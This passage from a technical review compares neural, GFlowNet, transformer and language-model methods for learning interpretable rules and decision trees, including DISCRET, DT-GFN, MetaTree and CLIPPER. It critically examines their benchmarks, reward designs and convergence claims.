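| TCGA (cancer genomics) | 0.098 | 0.202 (decision tree) | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| IHDP-C (treatment varies in amount) | 0.801 | 12.063 (BART) | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| News articles | 0.385 | 0.428 (decision tree) | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| Uganda satellite images | 1.662 | 1.676 (BART) | 1.707 | 1.662 |

(A causal forest combines many trees grown to estimate treatment effects, and BART adds up the predictions of several trees.)

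DISCRET is more accurate than the other interpretable methods on all five datasets, though barely on Uganda. It comes close to TransTEE on IHDP, but its error is about seven times TransTEE's on IHDP-C and six times on News. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap on IHDP-C to the complicated nonlinear formula that generates the outcomes. A rule with a handful of conditions gives one average for everyone it retrieves, so it can only roughly approximate an outcome that changes smoothly with many features. Even so, DISCRET's error on IHDP-C was far lower than BART's, which was still 4.323 with ten trees.

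The lead over causal forests on IHDP is not secure. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the number of infants and got these test errors.

| Infants | DISCRET | Causal forest | TransTEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 747 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

With all 747 infants, the causal forest is slightly ahead, but the spreads of 0.05 and 0.06 make this a tie. Wu and colleagues' own figures don't support their claims that DISCRET beats every interpretable method in this experiment and can beat TransTEE when there are fewer than 200 infants. DISCRET does seem to have a real advantage over causal forests when data are scarce.

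In the last column of the first table, the prediction is a weighted average of one from TransTEE's network and one from the rule:

combined outcome = (network's outcome + λ · rule's outcome) / (1 + λ)

If the network predicts 5.0, the rule predicts 6.5 and λ is 2, the combined prediction is 6.0. This combination was more accurate than TransTEE alone on all five datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rules make the network rely on fewer features, which reduces its errors on new cases. But the rule explains only part of the combined prediction, and they do not class the combination as interpretable.

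### An average can hide individual errors

The IHDP figures measure the error in the average effect, which is

| average of the true effects − average of the estimated effects |

This is an odd measure for a method meant to estimate individual effects. Suppose home visits would raise one infant's score by 2 and another's by 6. A method that predicted 6 for the first and 2 for the second would be wrong by 4 both times, but its average would be exactly right. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) warns that the error in the average can be small even when a method recovers individual effects imperfectly. *GeoACE* (2026), which introduces another effect estimator, interprets this error alongside an individual measure because positive and negative errors can cancel.

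The usual individual measure is the root of PEHE, the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects:

√PEHE = √( average of (estimated effect − true effect)² )

In the example of the two infants, √PEHE is 4. Wu and colleagues don't report it for IHDP, where it can differ widely from the average-effect error. In *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025), the proposed method had average-effect errors of 0.105 to 0.115 on new IHDP cases, while its √PEHE was 0.670 to 0.746, more than six times as large. Those average-effect errors are lower than DISCRET's 0.150, although the experimental setups may differ.

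*Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) describes a common version of IHDP in which the average effect on treated infants is 4. An error of 0.150 is small on that scale, but a method could get a perfect score without any rules by giving every infant the true average. DISCRET's training curve suggests that the average is easy to estimate, since the test error was about 0.14 after the first few rounds of training and about 0.12 at its best, after 200 rounds. If the networks learned to choose much better conditions during that time, the improvement hardly showed in this measure.

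The results for IHDP-C and News are more informative about individual predictions because they measure errors in each case's predicted outcomes. DISCRET trails TransTEE most clearly on these two datasets.

### When a training case retrieves itself

Every rule that DISCRET builds is true of the case it was built for, and the query runs on the training data. The query for a training case will therefore also return that case unless the program excludes it, and Wu and colleagues don't mention doing so. If the case stays in, its own outcome is part of the average used to predict that outcome.

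Suppose a visited infant scored 2 points higher than similar visited infants, purely by chance. No rule should be able to predict those 2 points. The table shows what happens if α = 1 and the infant counts towards its own prediction.

| Visited infants in the group, including this one | Error | V |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The reward is highest for a rule that excludes all other visited infants. The group needs only one unvisited infant. With six conditions and only 747 infants, such rules are probably easy to find. A new infant, whose outcome isn't in the database, would then get an estimate based on one or two others.

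We can't tell from the published results whether this happened. DISCRET's error on IHDP rises from 0.089 on training cases to 0.150 on new ones, as we would expect if it had. But TransTEE makes no query, and its error rises in almost the same proportion, from 0.081 to 0.138. The figures also measure error in the average effect, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out and hide the problem.

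Leaving each training case out of its own average would remove the incentive. DISCRET could also discount small groups, as Lee and colleagues do in SELOR. They warn that class shares computed from few cases are unreliable, so they add imaginary cases to each class, much like the Laplace estimate in CN2.

The reward has another problem that leaving the case out would not fix. For a visited infant, V depends only on the other visited infants in the group. The effect estimate also uses the average for the unvisited infants, which could be badly wrong without reducing the reward. Training on unvisited infants rewards accuracy in that average, but their rules may retrieve different groups. No rule is directly rewarded for getting both averages right for the same infant.

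### Conditions that do nothing

The user fixes the length of a rule, so DISCRET's networks can't stop adding conditions once the rule is good enough, and the reward favors padding it with unnecessary ones.

Suppose K is 6 and two conditions already retrieve the best possible group. The safest way to add four more is to choose conditions that every infant in the group meets, such as "weight ≤ 5 kilograms". Each one leaves V unchanged and earns a reward of 0, while excluding useful cases would lose reward. A reader of the finished explanation sees six conditions and can't tell that four of them did nothing. If the networks instead choose conditions that exclude a few infants by chance, the extra conditions look more meaningful but make the estimate less reliable.

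If deleting a condition doesn't change the retrieved group, it doesn't change the prediction either, so a clean-up step like FOIL's could easily remove the padding without reducing accuracy. A small penalty for each condition would also discourage conditions that barely improve the prediction.

SELOR solves this more neatly with an empty condition, which it can choose whenever another condition would not be useful. In one cluster of short reviews, explanations contained about two empty conditions on average. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviews gave the model too little evidence, and the model was less accurate on them. The length of a rule can therefore be informative, but only if the method can vary it.

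### The convergence theorem

Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they interpret as showing that if the true explanations are consistent, training can find them perfectly. It assumes that outcomes follow

y = f(K of the features) + c · t + ε

where f is some function, t is the treatment, c is a constant, and ε is normally distributed noise with a variance above zero. The theorem states that the squared error of DISCRET's estimated effects converges to zero with probability 1.

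This model gives everyone the same treatment effect, c. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* points out that estimating individual effects then reduces to the much simpler problem of estimating the average effect. If researchers had assigned the treatment at random, even an empty rule would be enough, because the difference in average outcome between all treated and all untreated cases estimates c. The theorem therefore doesn't cover effects that differ from person to person, which is when people most need individual explanations.

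It also assumes that all features are discrete. Birth weight and most other medical measurements are continuous, and the value network's only function is to choose thresholds for them.

The proof relies on a classical result for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate Q-value for every state-action pair and updates each one independently. But DISCRET's networks share their weights across all states, so an update for one infant changes the scores for others. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for a simplified version with a one-layer feature network and no encoder, but that network also shares its weights. It also can't represent every possible table of Q-values, because it essentially adds up separate contributions from its inputs.

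The most serious problem is in the lemma from which they derive the theorem. It states that the predicted outcome converges to the actual outcome with zero error on new cases. But the actual outcome includes the noise ε, which no feature can predict. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error on a new case is at least 1, however good the rule is. The error could reach zero only on training cases that retrieve themselves, which would be overfitting.

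The theorem's conclusion about the effect could still hold under stronger assumptions, because noise averages out in large groups. With 20 treated and 20 untreated cases and a noise variance of 1, the typical error of the estimated effect is about 0.32. This error shrinks as the groups grow, but more training on the same data does not reduce it by itself. As stated, the theorem adds little support for DISCRET, so the case for it has to rest on the experiments.

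### Other neural rule builders and newer methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) groups SELOR with ENRL and FINRule, two other systems that learn rules inside a neural network. Wu and colleagues adapted ENRL, among other methods, for comparison with DISCRET. ENRL's error on IHDP was 3.759, which is almost as bad as predicting no effect if the average effect is about 4. An error that large suggests the adaptation failed, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether rewards work better than gradients for learning rules.

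Two newer approaches to treatment effects don't train a policy to choose conditions. *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025) generates rules, then fits an additive model that combines them with linear terms. This lets a reader compare any two of several treatments. In simulations, the best version tended to beat two standard black-box approaches when the effects were linear or changed in steps, and was slightly less accurate when they were nonlinear. The paper's evaluation includes a version of PEHE, so it gives more direct evidence about individual effects than DISCRET's IHDP results do.

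*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) keeps a flexible model for the predictions and explains its treatment choice for each patient. It uses a neural network to generate realistic synthetic patients similar to the real one, then fits a mixture of simple models to them. In simulations, the method accurately recovered how much each feature mattered for each patient. Its main application is managing the side effects of breast cancer treatment. Using realistic synthetic patients should reduce the problem Anchors has with implausible altered cases. However, the explanation depends on how well the simple models match the flexible one, whereas DISCRET's rule determines its prediction exactly.

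## Networks trained to sample or imitate sequences of splits

DISCRET picks the highest-scoring feature and value at each step, so it gives one rule per case. DT-GFN and MetaTree are networks that build decision trees, in which each path is a conjunctive rule. DT-GFN learns to draw trees at random, giving better trees a higher probability, while MetaTree learns to copy the splits of older tree learners.

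### How DT-GFN builds a tree

Mahfoud and colleagues start with an empty tree. The state is the tree built so far, in which each position holds a test, a leaf or nothing yet. At each step, the network decides whether to stop. If it continues, it chooses a leaf to split and a feature, and then one of the evenly spaced thresholds for that feature.

The program masks any threshold that would leave one side of the split empty, setting its probability to zero. After "debt ≤ 40" in the loan table, for example, no remaining row has an income above 70, so the network can't split income at 75. The tree is finished when the network stops or no valid split remains.

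The network scores a leaf's possible splits using only the path to that leaf, which is a partial rule. This is reasonable because a split elsewhere in the tree doesn't change which cases reach the leaf. The network learns about a dataset through the rewards given to its trees, without taking the data as input, so every new dataset needs a newly trained network.

### The reward for a finished tree

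The reward for a tree T with n tests is

R(T) = P( recorded outcomes, given the cases and T ) · e^(−βn)

The first factor is the likelihood, which measures how well the tree fits the outcomes. To calculate it for a leaf, we can go through the leaf's cases one by one and predict each outcome from the earlier ones. With two classes and the paper's settings, the probability of "yes" is

(earlier "yes" cases + 0.1) / (earlier cases + 0.2)

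For a leaf with four approvals, this gives 0.1/0.2 × 1.1/1.2 × 2.1/2.2 × 3.1/3.2, or about 0.42. The tree's likelihood is the product of these values over all its leaves, and mixed leaves make it much smaller. The second factor penalizes the tree for each test. If we treat this factor as the tree's probability before seeing the outcomes, R(T) is proportional to the tree's posterior probability, which is its probability after seeing them.

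Mahfoud and colleagues suggest setting the penalty to

β ≈ log 4 + log d + log t

for d features and t thresholds per feature. The number of possible tree shapes grows roughly as 4ⁿ, and each test can use any of d features and t thresholds, so there are about (4dt)ⁿ trees with n tests. The penalty offsets this number, which stops large trees from dominating just because there are so many of them. With 4 features and 9 thresholds, e^β is 4 · 4 · 9 = 144. Each extra test must therefore raise the likelihood about 144-fold to earn its place.

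This standard is strict for small datasets. In the loan table, the test "debt ≤ 40" makes the outcomes 10.5 times as likely as they are under an empty tree, which has no tests. Adding "income ≥ 38" multiplies that by another 91, to about 950. With three features and nine thresholds, two tests would have to raise the likelihood by a factor of 108² = 11,664 to match the empty tree's reward, so the empty tree would have the higher reward.

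The experimental settings that Mahfoud and colleagues list leave out log t. Without that term, two tests on the loan table would need only a 12² = 144-fold improvement, and the loan tree would easily score higher than the empty tree. The debt test alone would still fall short of the 12-fold improvement it needs, so a greedy learner with the same penalty would stop at the empty tree. DT-GFN can find the better tree because it scores the two tests together.

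### Trajectory balance

DT-GFN is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which builds objects step by step and is trained to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. If only two trees were possible, with rewards of 6 and 2, it should build the first tree 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. A network trained only to maximise the reward would always build the first tree.

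Calculating these probabilities directly would require the total reward of all possible trees, and there are too many to add up. With 20 two-valued features, there are about 8 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. DT-GFN therefore learns an estimate of the total, Z, along with its policy during training.

1. Multiply the probabilities of all the choices that led to the tree. Call the result F.
2. Calculate the tree's reward, R.
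3. Find the share of the reward that belongs to this order of construction, B. A tree with a test at the root and one on each side can be built in two orders, so B is 1/2 for each.
4. Adjust the network and Z to reduce the trajectory-balance loss, ( log(Z · F) − log(B · R) )².

In the example with two trees, suppose each can be built in only one order, Z has its correct value of 8, and the network builds the first tree half the time. Then Z · F is 4 and B · R is 6, so the loss is 0.16. Training will raise the first tree's probability towards 0.75, where the loss is zero. If the loss is zero for every order in which each tree can be built, the network samples trees exactly in proportion to their rewards.

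Mahfoud and colleagues randomize up to 10 percent of the network's choices during training so that it doesn't repeat the same few trees. They also keep the 100 best trees found so far and reuse some of them in each round.

### Results on four small datasets

Mahfoud and colleagues compared single trees of at most five levels on four standard datasets, averaging over five train-test splits. The table gives test accuracy, with the average number of nodes (tests plus leaves) in brackets. MAPTree searches for the tree with the highest posterior probability.

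| Dataset | Test cases per split | DT-GFN | CART with Gini impurity | MAPTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 30 | 98% (8.6) | 94.9% (14.6) | 87.3% (3.8) |
| Wine | 36 | 97% (8.6) | 87.6% (17.8) | 91.4% (4.8) |
| Breast Cancer | 114 | 95% (6.2) | 92.3% (34.6) | 92.8% (5.0) |
| Raisin | 180 | 90% (27.0) | 85.2% (29.8) | 83.4% (7.8) |

On all four datasets, DT-GFN had the highest accuracy of the ten methods tested. Its trees for Breast Cancer had two or three tests on average, compared with about 17 for CART, which makes them much easier to read. Mahfoud and colleagues describe their trees as the shortest, but MAPTree's were smaller on every dataset.

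The datasets are tiny. DT-GFN's lead over CART on Iris is about five more correct predictions out of 150. In a second comparison on Raisin, with different splits, its accuracy was 85.6 percent, less than a percentage point above the best competitor.

Every method built 1,000 trees and kept one. DT-GFN and the other Bayesian methods kept the tree with the highest posterior, which penalizes larger trees, while CART and the rest kept the tree with the highest training accuracy, which favors overfitted trees. Part of CART's disadvantage may come from this selection rule.

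Keeping only the most probable of 1,000 sampled trees turns the sampler into a search for one best tree, so these results provide little evidence about the value of sampling. Averaging the predictions of 1,000 sampled trees gave accuracies of 97.3, 98.3, 95.4 and 88.3 percent on the four datasets, better than the single tree on two and worse on two. A reader who wants an explanation can therefore use the single tree without losing much accuracy.

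Better evidence that DT-GFN can look beyond the next split comes from an exclusive-or test with 1,000 cases, two relevant features and up to 18 irrelevant ones. DT-GFN kept perfect accuracy as Mahfoud and colleagues added irrelevant features, while a greedy random forest got worse. But when all 20 features have two values, there are only 8,000 trees of depth two, and a standard training run builds or replays about 10,000, so DT-GFN could have tried almost all of them. Its perfect score with irrelevant numeric features is more impressive, because numeric features allow many more trees.

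### MetaTree and its two teachers

DT-GFN has to find good trees by trial and error on each dataset. *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one network, MetaTree, on hundreds of datasets and applies it to new ones without further training.

MetaTree is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes a table of up to 256 cases and 10 features, along with each case's outcome, and scores every cell. The cell with the highest score gives both the feature and the threshold. If the highest-scoring cell in the loan table were applicant 4's income, which is 41, MetaTree would split income at 41. It then runs again on the cases on each side of the split, until the tree reaches a fixed depth.

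To create the training examples, Zhuang and colleagues repeatedly drew 256 cases and 10 features from a dataset and built two trees of depth two, one with CART and one with GOSDT, which searches for an optimal tree. They built 10.8 million trees in total and recorded each tree's accuracy on held-out cases.

MetaTree first learned to imitate GOSDT's splits. In the second phase, it imitated whichever of the two trees did better on the held-out cases. The training target gives partial credit to thresholds close to the teacher's, since they often divide the cases in almost the same way. Skipping the first phase lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in tests with 100 trees per dataset.

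Zhuang and colleagues tested MetaTree on 91 datasets held out of training. With single trees of depth two, MetaTree ranked first on 72 datasets, GOSDT on 13 and CART on 2. MetaTree also beat the greedy methods on average at depths three and four, although it had trained only on trees of depth two. Its lead is large, but the 91 datasets are not all independent, since they include five versions of one artificial dataset.

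### What the exclusive-or test shows

MetaTree's training should teach it to split greedily when that works and to plan ahead when it doesn't. To check this, Zhuang and colleagues looked at samples where CART and GOSDT chose clearly different splits. MetaTree's splits tended to resemble those of whichever method predicted new cases more accurately. The correlation was 0.64 after they excluded samples where the two methods were about equally accurate.

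Zhuang and colleagues also tested MetaTree on an artificial exclusive-or problem. Two numeric features define a square, which three splits divide into four rectangles with alternating classes, like a chessboard. The first split is useless without the other two. MetaTree reached 96.4 percent accuracy. When they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, it reached 73 percent, compared with 75 percent for a perfect tree, so its trees still matched the true pattern for about 96 percent of cases.

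MetaTree's training data included 10,000 trees for this kind of problem, so the test shows that it can recognise a familiar pattern in which greedy splitting fails. The training data did not include a harder version that needs 15 splits. Without noise, MetaTree's accuracy on that version was 12.8 points below perfect, so what it learned generalises beyond the familiar problem, but less reliably.

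The test also omits the case where greedy trees do worst on exclusive-or, in which two relevant features are hidden among a hundred. MetaTree accepts only ten features, so someone would first have to choose ten that include the relevant two, and a selection method that scores each feature separately would probably discard those two.

### A successor without teachers

Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, trained a transformer without teacher trees. It reads a table and produces a complete tree of depth five at once. They trained it on artificial datasets to produce trees that predict the outcomes well, approximating the gradients through discrete choices, as SELOR and FLARE do.

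They compared MotherTree with other tree learners on 64 real datasets. The table shows the average area under the ROC curve on 30 of these datasets, each with two classes. The area is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tuned version of MotherTree keeps adjusting the finished tree on the new data.

| Training cases | CART | MetaTree | MotherTree | MotherTree, tuned |
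|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.647 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| 400 | 0.697 | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.701 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.633 | 0.722 | 0.728 |

MetaTree does worse than CART at every size, the opposite of what Zhuang and colleagues found. The comparison disadvantages MetaTree because the trees have five levels and it was trained on trees with two. It also can't use more than 256 cases, which would explain why it stops improving. Even so, this comparison makes MetaTree's original results look less general.

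MotherTree helps most when data are scarce, and CART overtakes it at 1,000 cases. In a test that combined parity patterns with misleading features, each informative on its own, the tuned version of MotherTree resisted the misleading features better than most other learners. But when the pattern involved five features and none were misleading, gradient-based trees did worse than CART. Wang and Johansson conclude that training on many datasets gives the search a better starting point but doesn't solve parity.

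The tree's fixed shape is a drawback for explanation. Every path has five tests, even when fewer would do, and some paths contain contradictory tests, such as an income below 38 and then above 50. A reader would want a program to prune the unneeded tests and impossible paths before seeing the rules.

### When reinforcement learning can't find a small tree

Zhuang and colleagues chose imitation partly because reinforcement learning had worked poorly in an early experiment. They rewarded a network for the accuracy of its trees on the exclusive-or problem, with no noise or irrelevant features. Over 30 runs, training was highly unstable and accuracy rarely exceeded 95 percent, while imitation quickly reached 97 or 98 percent.

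Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, found a similar failure on even smaller problems. They studied a method that Topin and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a network either chooses another test or predicts the class. The network receives only the current bounds on each feature, such as "debt is at most 40", and not the case itself, because a tree has to apply the same test to every case that reaches a node.

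Each problem had 16 data points and two features, and a tree with two levels of tests could classify every point correctly. Kohler and colleagues tried two standard algorithms with two learning rates, and ran each version five times on seven problems. No version found the best tree consistently, and the result was often a tree with no tests.

A test lowers the reward unless the network makes good choices afterwards, which an untrained network doesn't. Predicting immediately therefore earns more reward at first, and the network becomes less likely to choose a test. The training rule also multiplies each adjustment by the current probability of the action, so once tests become rare, the network hardly learns about them.

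Kohler and colleagues then replaced the networks with tables and calculated every value exactly. This version always found the best tree, so the formulation is sound and the failure comes from the networks' approximations. They therefore kept the tables and added entropy regularisation, which discourages the policy from committing to one action too early, and they proved that this method converges to the best tradeoff between accuracy and size. But the number of possible table entries grows quickly. With 25 features, ten thresholds and six tests, the upper bound is (2 · 10 · 25)⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶.

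These results don't rule out reinforcement learning for rules. The algorithms mostly used default settings, and DISCRET avoids the hidden-case problem because it builds a separate rule for each case and can see that case throughout. DT-GFN is also closely related to reinforcement learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) explains that training a GFlowNet is equivalent to reinforcement learning with entropy regularisation if the shares of reward for different construction orders are fixed. DT-GFN fixes these shares, so its success on small datasets fits with Kohler and colleagues' finding that entropy regularisation helps.

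### One rule or many

The three systems differ most in what a user gets and what a new dataset costs.

| | DISCRET | DT-GFN | MetaTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | rewards | rewards | splits made by other learners |
| Picks a condition by | highest score | random draw | highest score |
| Produces | one rule per case | many trees per dataset | one tree per dataset |
| For a new dataset | trains a new network | trains a new network | runs the same network |

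MetaTree is by far the fastest of these networks to use on a new dataset. It builds a tree of depth two in 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 26 seconds for GOSDT and 0.05 seconds for CART. DT-GFN took 3 to 7 seconds per training round at depth four, and the standard setting is 100 rounds. Once trained, it could sample 1,000 trees in about half a second.

Sampling can reveal alternatives that are missed by taking only the top choice. On the loan table, "debt ≥ 17.5" can replace "income ≥ 38" without changing the groups, so both trees have the same reward. If both thresholds were available, a perfectly trained DT-GFN would draw the two trees equally often. A user who saw both would know that the data aren't enough to tell whether income matters, while a user of MetaTree or CART would see only one tree. DISCRET could offer something similar by sampling from its value network's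 probabilities instead of taking the most probable value.

However, Mahfoud and colleagues don't measure how varied their sampled trees are, and a correct sampler may produce very little variety. Each training set from the Raisin dataset has 720 cases. If one tree gives every recorded outcome a probability 1 percent higher than another tree, its likelihood is 1.01⁷²⁰, or about 1,300, times as high. With a large dataset, nearly all the samples could be the same tree, even if a slightly less accurate one would be easier to understand.

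Samples can also lack variety because training missed some of the good trees. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet that explores through occasional random choices, as DT-GFN does, may keep returning to regions it has already learned well and misrepresent others. Replaying the best trees helps only after the network has found them. A user can't easily distinguish this failure from a posterior that is concentrated on one tree, although training several networks from different starting points would give some indication.

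da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, point to another weakness of GFlowNets. The reward usually arrives only when the object is complete, so the network learns little about which step was good. Trees offer a way around this, because every partial tree can already make predictions and has a reward of its own. DT-GFN's loss uses only the reward of the finished tree, so there seems to be room for improvement.

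Imitation avoids sparse rewards because the teacher provides a target for every split. But MetaTree can only learn from the trees its teachers produce, so if CART and GOSDT both miss a pattern, the better of their two trees still becomes the target. Zhuang and colleagues tried replacing the real outcomes in the training data with the teacher tree's own predictions, so that each teacher tree fit its dataset perfectly. Accuracy on the held-out datasets fell by 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that MetaTree benefits from learning from trees fitted to noisy real data, including their errors.

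## Language models that propose the next rule

MetaTree learns only from the numbers in a table, while a language model can also use the column names. It has learned in training that people with degrees tend to earn more, so it can suggest a condition on education from very few cases or none.

Kumar and colleagues use this knowledge in CLIPPER, which keeps SLIPPER's loop of adding one rule at a time and reweighting the cases. CLIPPER has a language model write each conjunctive rule whole instead of growing it greedily, so the model chooses all of a rule's features, operators and thresholds together.

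### How CLIPPER adds a rule

Each round has four steps.

1. The program draws up to 100 training cases at random, favouring those with high weights. It lists them in a table with their feature names, outcomes and weights.
2. The language model reads the table and writes a rule as a short Python function. Most of the experiments use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from Google.
3. The program runs the function on all the training cases and calculates SLIPPER's p and q, the weights of the positives and negatives that the rule covers.
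4. If √p − √q is higher than it would be for a rule covering every case, the program keeps the rule and gives it a vote, as in SLIPPER. Otherwise it adjusts the vote of the default rule. It then reweights the cases and draws a new sample.

Scoring on the full data protects against rules that fit the 100 sampled cases by luck. The prompt specifies a single conjunction, but the program doesn't check that the function is one. After training, CLIPPER predicts by running the saved functions, without calling a language model.

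Showing the model more cases didn't reduce its average error. On ten datasets that Kumar and colleagues used for development, the error was 20.5 percent with samples of 100, 20.8 percent with 200 and 20.9 percent with 400. The model also made counting mistakes on long samples, so they tried two ways of giving it statistics from the full data instead of more rows.

With the coverage tool, the model can submit up to six possible rules and receive the p and q of each over all the training cases before it commits to a rule. With hints, the prompt includes the best single condition that SLIPPER's search found for each feature, along with the weight that condition covers in the sample and in the full data. Each hint involves only one feature, so the hints can't reveal an exclusive-or pattern.

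### A rule for high incomes

Kumar and colleagues publish the model's tool calls for a few rules. One comes from the first round on census data, which covers 250 people, 60 of whom earn over $50,000. The model tested four rules.

| Rule tested | High earners covered | Others covered | √p − √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| married, education ≥ 13 | 19 | 10 | 0.235 |
| married, education ≥ 13, hours ≥ 40 | 17 | 8 | 0.231 |
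| capital gain > 7,000 | 12 | 0 | 0.316 |
| married, education ≥ 13, hours ≥ 40, age ≥ 30 | 17 | 6 | 0.250 |

(The default rule has already balanced the two classes, so each high earner weighs about three times as much as anyone else.)

The model returned the last rule, and the program kept it. The rule's thresholds seem to come from general knowledge. In this dataset 13 is the code for a bachelor's degree, 40 hours is a standard working week, and 30 is a round age. The model used the tool to check these values but not to improve them, since it never tried a second threshold for a feature with the rest of the rule unchanged.

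The model also didn't return the best rule it had found. The capital-gain rule has a clearly better SLIPPER score, and adding the condition on working hours lowered the score. In an example about customers leaving a phone company, the model again returned a rule that scored lower (0.243) than another it had tested (0.254). Three examples can't show how common this is, but a simple fix would be for the program to keep the highest-scoring rule the model tests. The model may also recover a good rule by proposing it again in a later round.

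### CLIPPER against SLIPPER

In the cleanest comparison, both learners get the same 100-case samples, so only the way of building a rule differs. With 1,200 training cases, CLIPPER's average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5 percent and SLIPPER's was 23.4 percent. CLIPPER also had lower error at the eight other training sizes.

But SLIPPER doesn't need to work from a sample. The table compares the average test error, in percent, of SLIPPER's ordinary version, which searches all the training cases, with that of several versions of CLIPPER.

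| Method | 100 cases | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER, searching all cases | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| CLIPPER, sample only | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| CLIPPER with the coverage tool | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| All rules in one function, with the coverage tool | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |

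The language model is most useful when data are scarce. Without hints, it beats the full search up to about 500 cases and then falls behind. At 2,000 cases, the full search has an error of 21.3 percent, and CLIPPER with the coverage tool has an error of 22.2 percent. About half of that gap comes from one dataset, on whether borrowers repay a home-equity loan. The tool seems to have made CLIPPER less accurate on that dataset, where the error was 32.4 percent with the tool and 30.7 percent without it.

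With hints, CLIPPER beats SLIPPER's full search at eight of the nine training sizes, but some of the leads are tiny. At 600 cases it is ahead by only 0.1 points, and if we include an eighth dataset, which is too small for the larger sizes, SLIPPER wins at 600 cases too. CLIPPER with hints also keeps more rules, averaging 15 at 1,200 cases compared with 8 for SLIPPER, so its slightly more accurate model takes about twice as long to check.

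Kumar and colleagues also let the model request new hints based only on the cases that a partial rule covers, so it can build a rule one condition at a time, much as a greedy learner does. This made little difference. The error was 21.9 percent at 1,200 cases and 21.5 percent at 2,000.

### Background knowledge or data

To find out why the model writes better rules from small samples, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features, categories and outcomes with meaningless identifiers such as "a01" and left the numbers unchanged. With 250 training cases, CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7 to 23.8 percent. SLIPPER, a greedy search that doesn't use names, has an error of 23.1 percent on the same datasets. Without the names, the language model is therefore no better than a greedy search and probably slightly worse. Its advantage comes from prior knowledge of subjects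 such as income or reoffending rather than from a better way of searching the data.

The model's knowledge doesn't always help. Hiding the names raised the error by 2 to 3 points on four datasets but lowered it by 2.2 points on another, about whether students go to college. The names may have misled the model there, although that result varied a lot between runs.

The names could help with the choice of feature or operator as well as the threshold, so this experiment doesn't show where the thresholds come from. The hints provide better evidence on that, because they contain thresholds fitted to the data. At 100 cases they made CLIPPER slightly worse, at 250 they changed nothing, and at 1,200 they reduced its error from 22.5 to 21.7 percent. This pattern makes sense if the model's own thresholds come mostly from background knowledge. The best threshold in 100 cases depends heavily on chance,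 while a standard working week is 40 hours whatever the sample. With 1,200 cases, the data can locate a threshold more accurately than a round number does. (The hints also show which features are useful, so better thresholds may not account for the whole gain.)

*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMT, a method that takes its thresholds entirely from background knowledge. A language model is given the names and types of the features but no cases. It writes at least ten single conditions and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. For diabetes, its conditions include "glucose < 140" and "BMI < 30", and a body mass index of 30 is the usual medical threshold for obesity. A program then arranges the conditions in a tree. At each split, it starts with the highest-confidence conditions and picks the one that best separates a few labelled cases. Finally, the model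 reviews each leaf and can change the leaf's prediction if it is more than 70 percent confident in a different one.

With two labelled cases per class, LLMT averaged 75.3 percent accuracy across eight datasets, compared with 63.7 percent for CART. On the diabetes dataset, increasing the number of labelled cases from 4 to 32 raised LLMT's accuracy from 76.4 to 77.0 percent and CART's from 54.6 to 68.6 percent. LLMT gains less from additional cases because it can't move a threshold to fit them.

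Language models that predict outcomes directly, without writing rules, also depend less on column names and task descriptions when they are given more labelled examples. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without real column names and a description of the task. With no labelled examples, this information raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.08 to 0.14 for four of the five models tested. With 64 examples, it added only 0.01 to 0.03.

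A model's apparent general knowledge could also be memory of a particular dataset. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested this by removing every case of one class from the examples in the prompt and asking Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the removed cases. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot predict the missing class. The model predicted it almost every time on two famous datasets, Iris and Breast Cancer, so it must have seen them in training.

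The tables in the CLIPPER experiments are also well known, and hiding the names would block both memory and general knowledge. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues hid the names in four datasets released in 2025, two of them synthetic, and had four language models predict the outcomes without any labelled examples. Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons.

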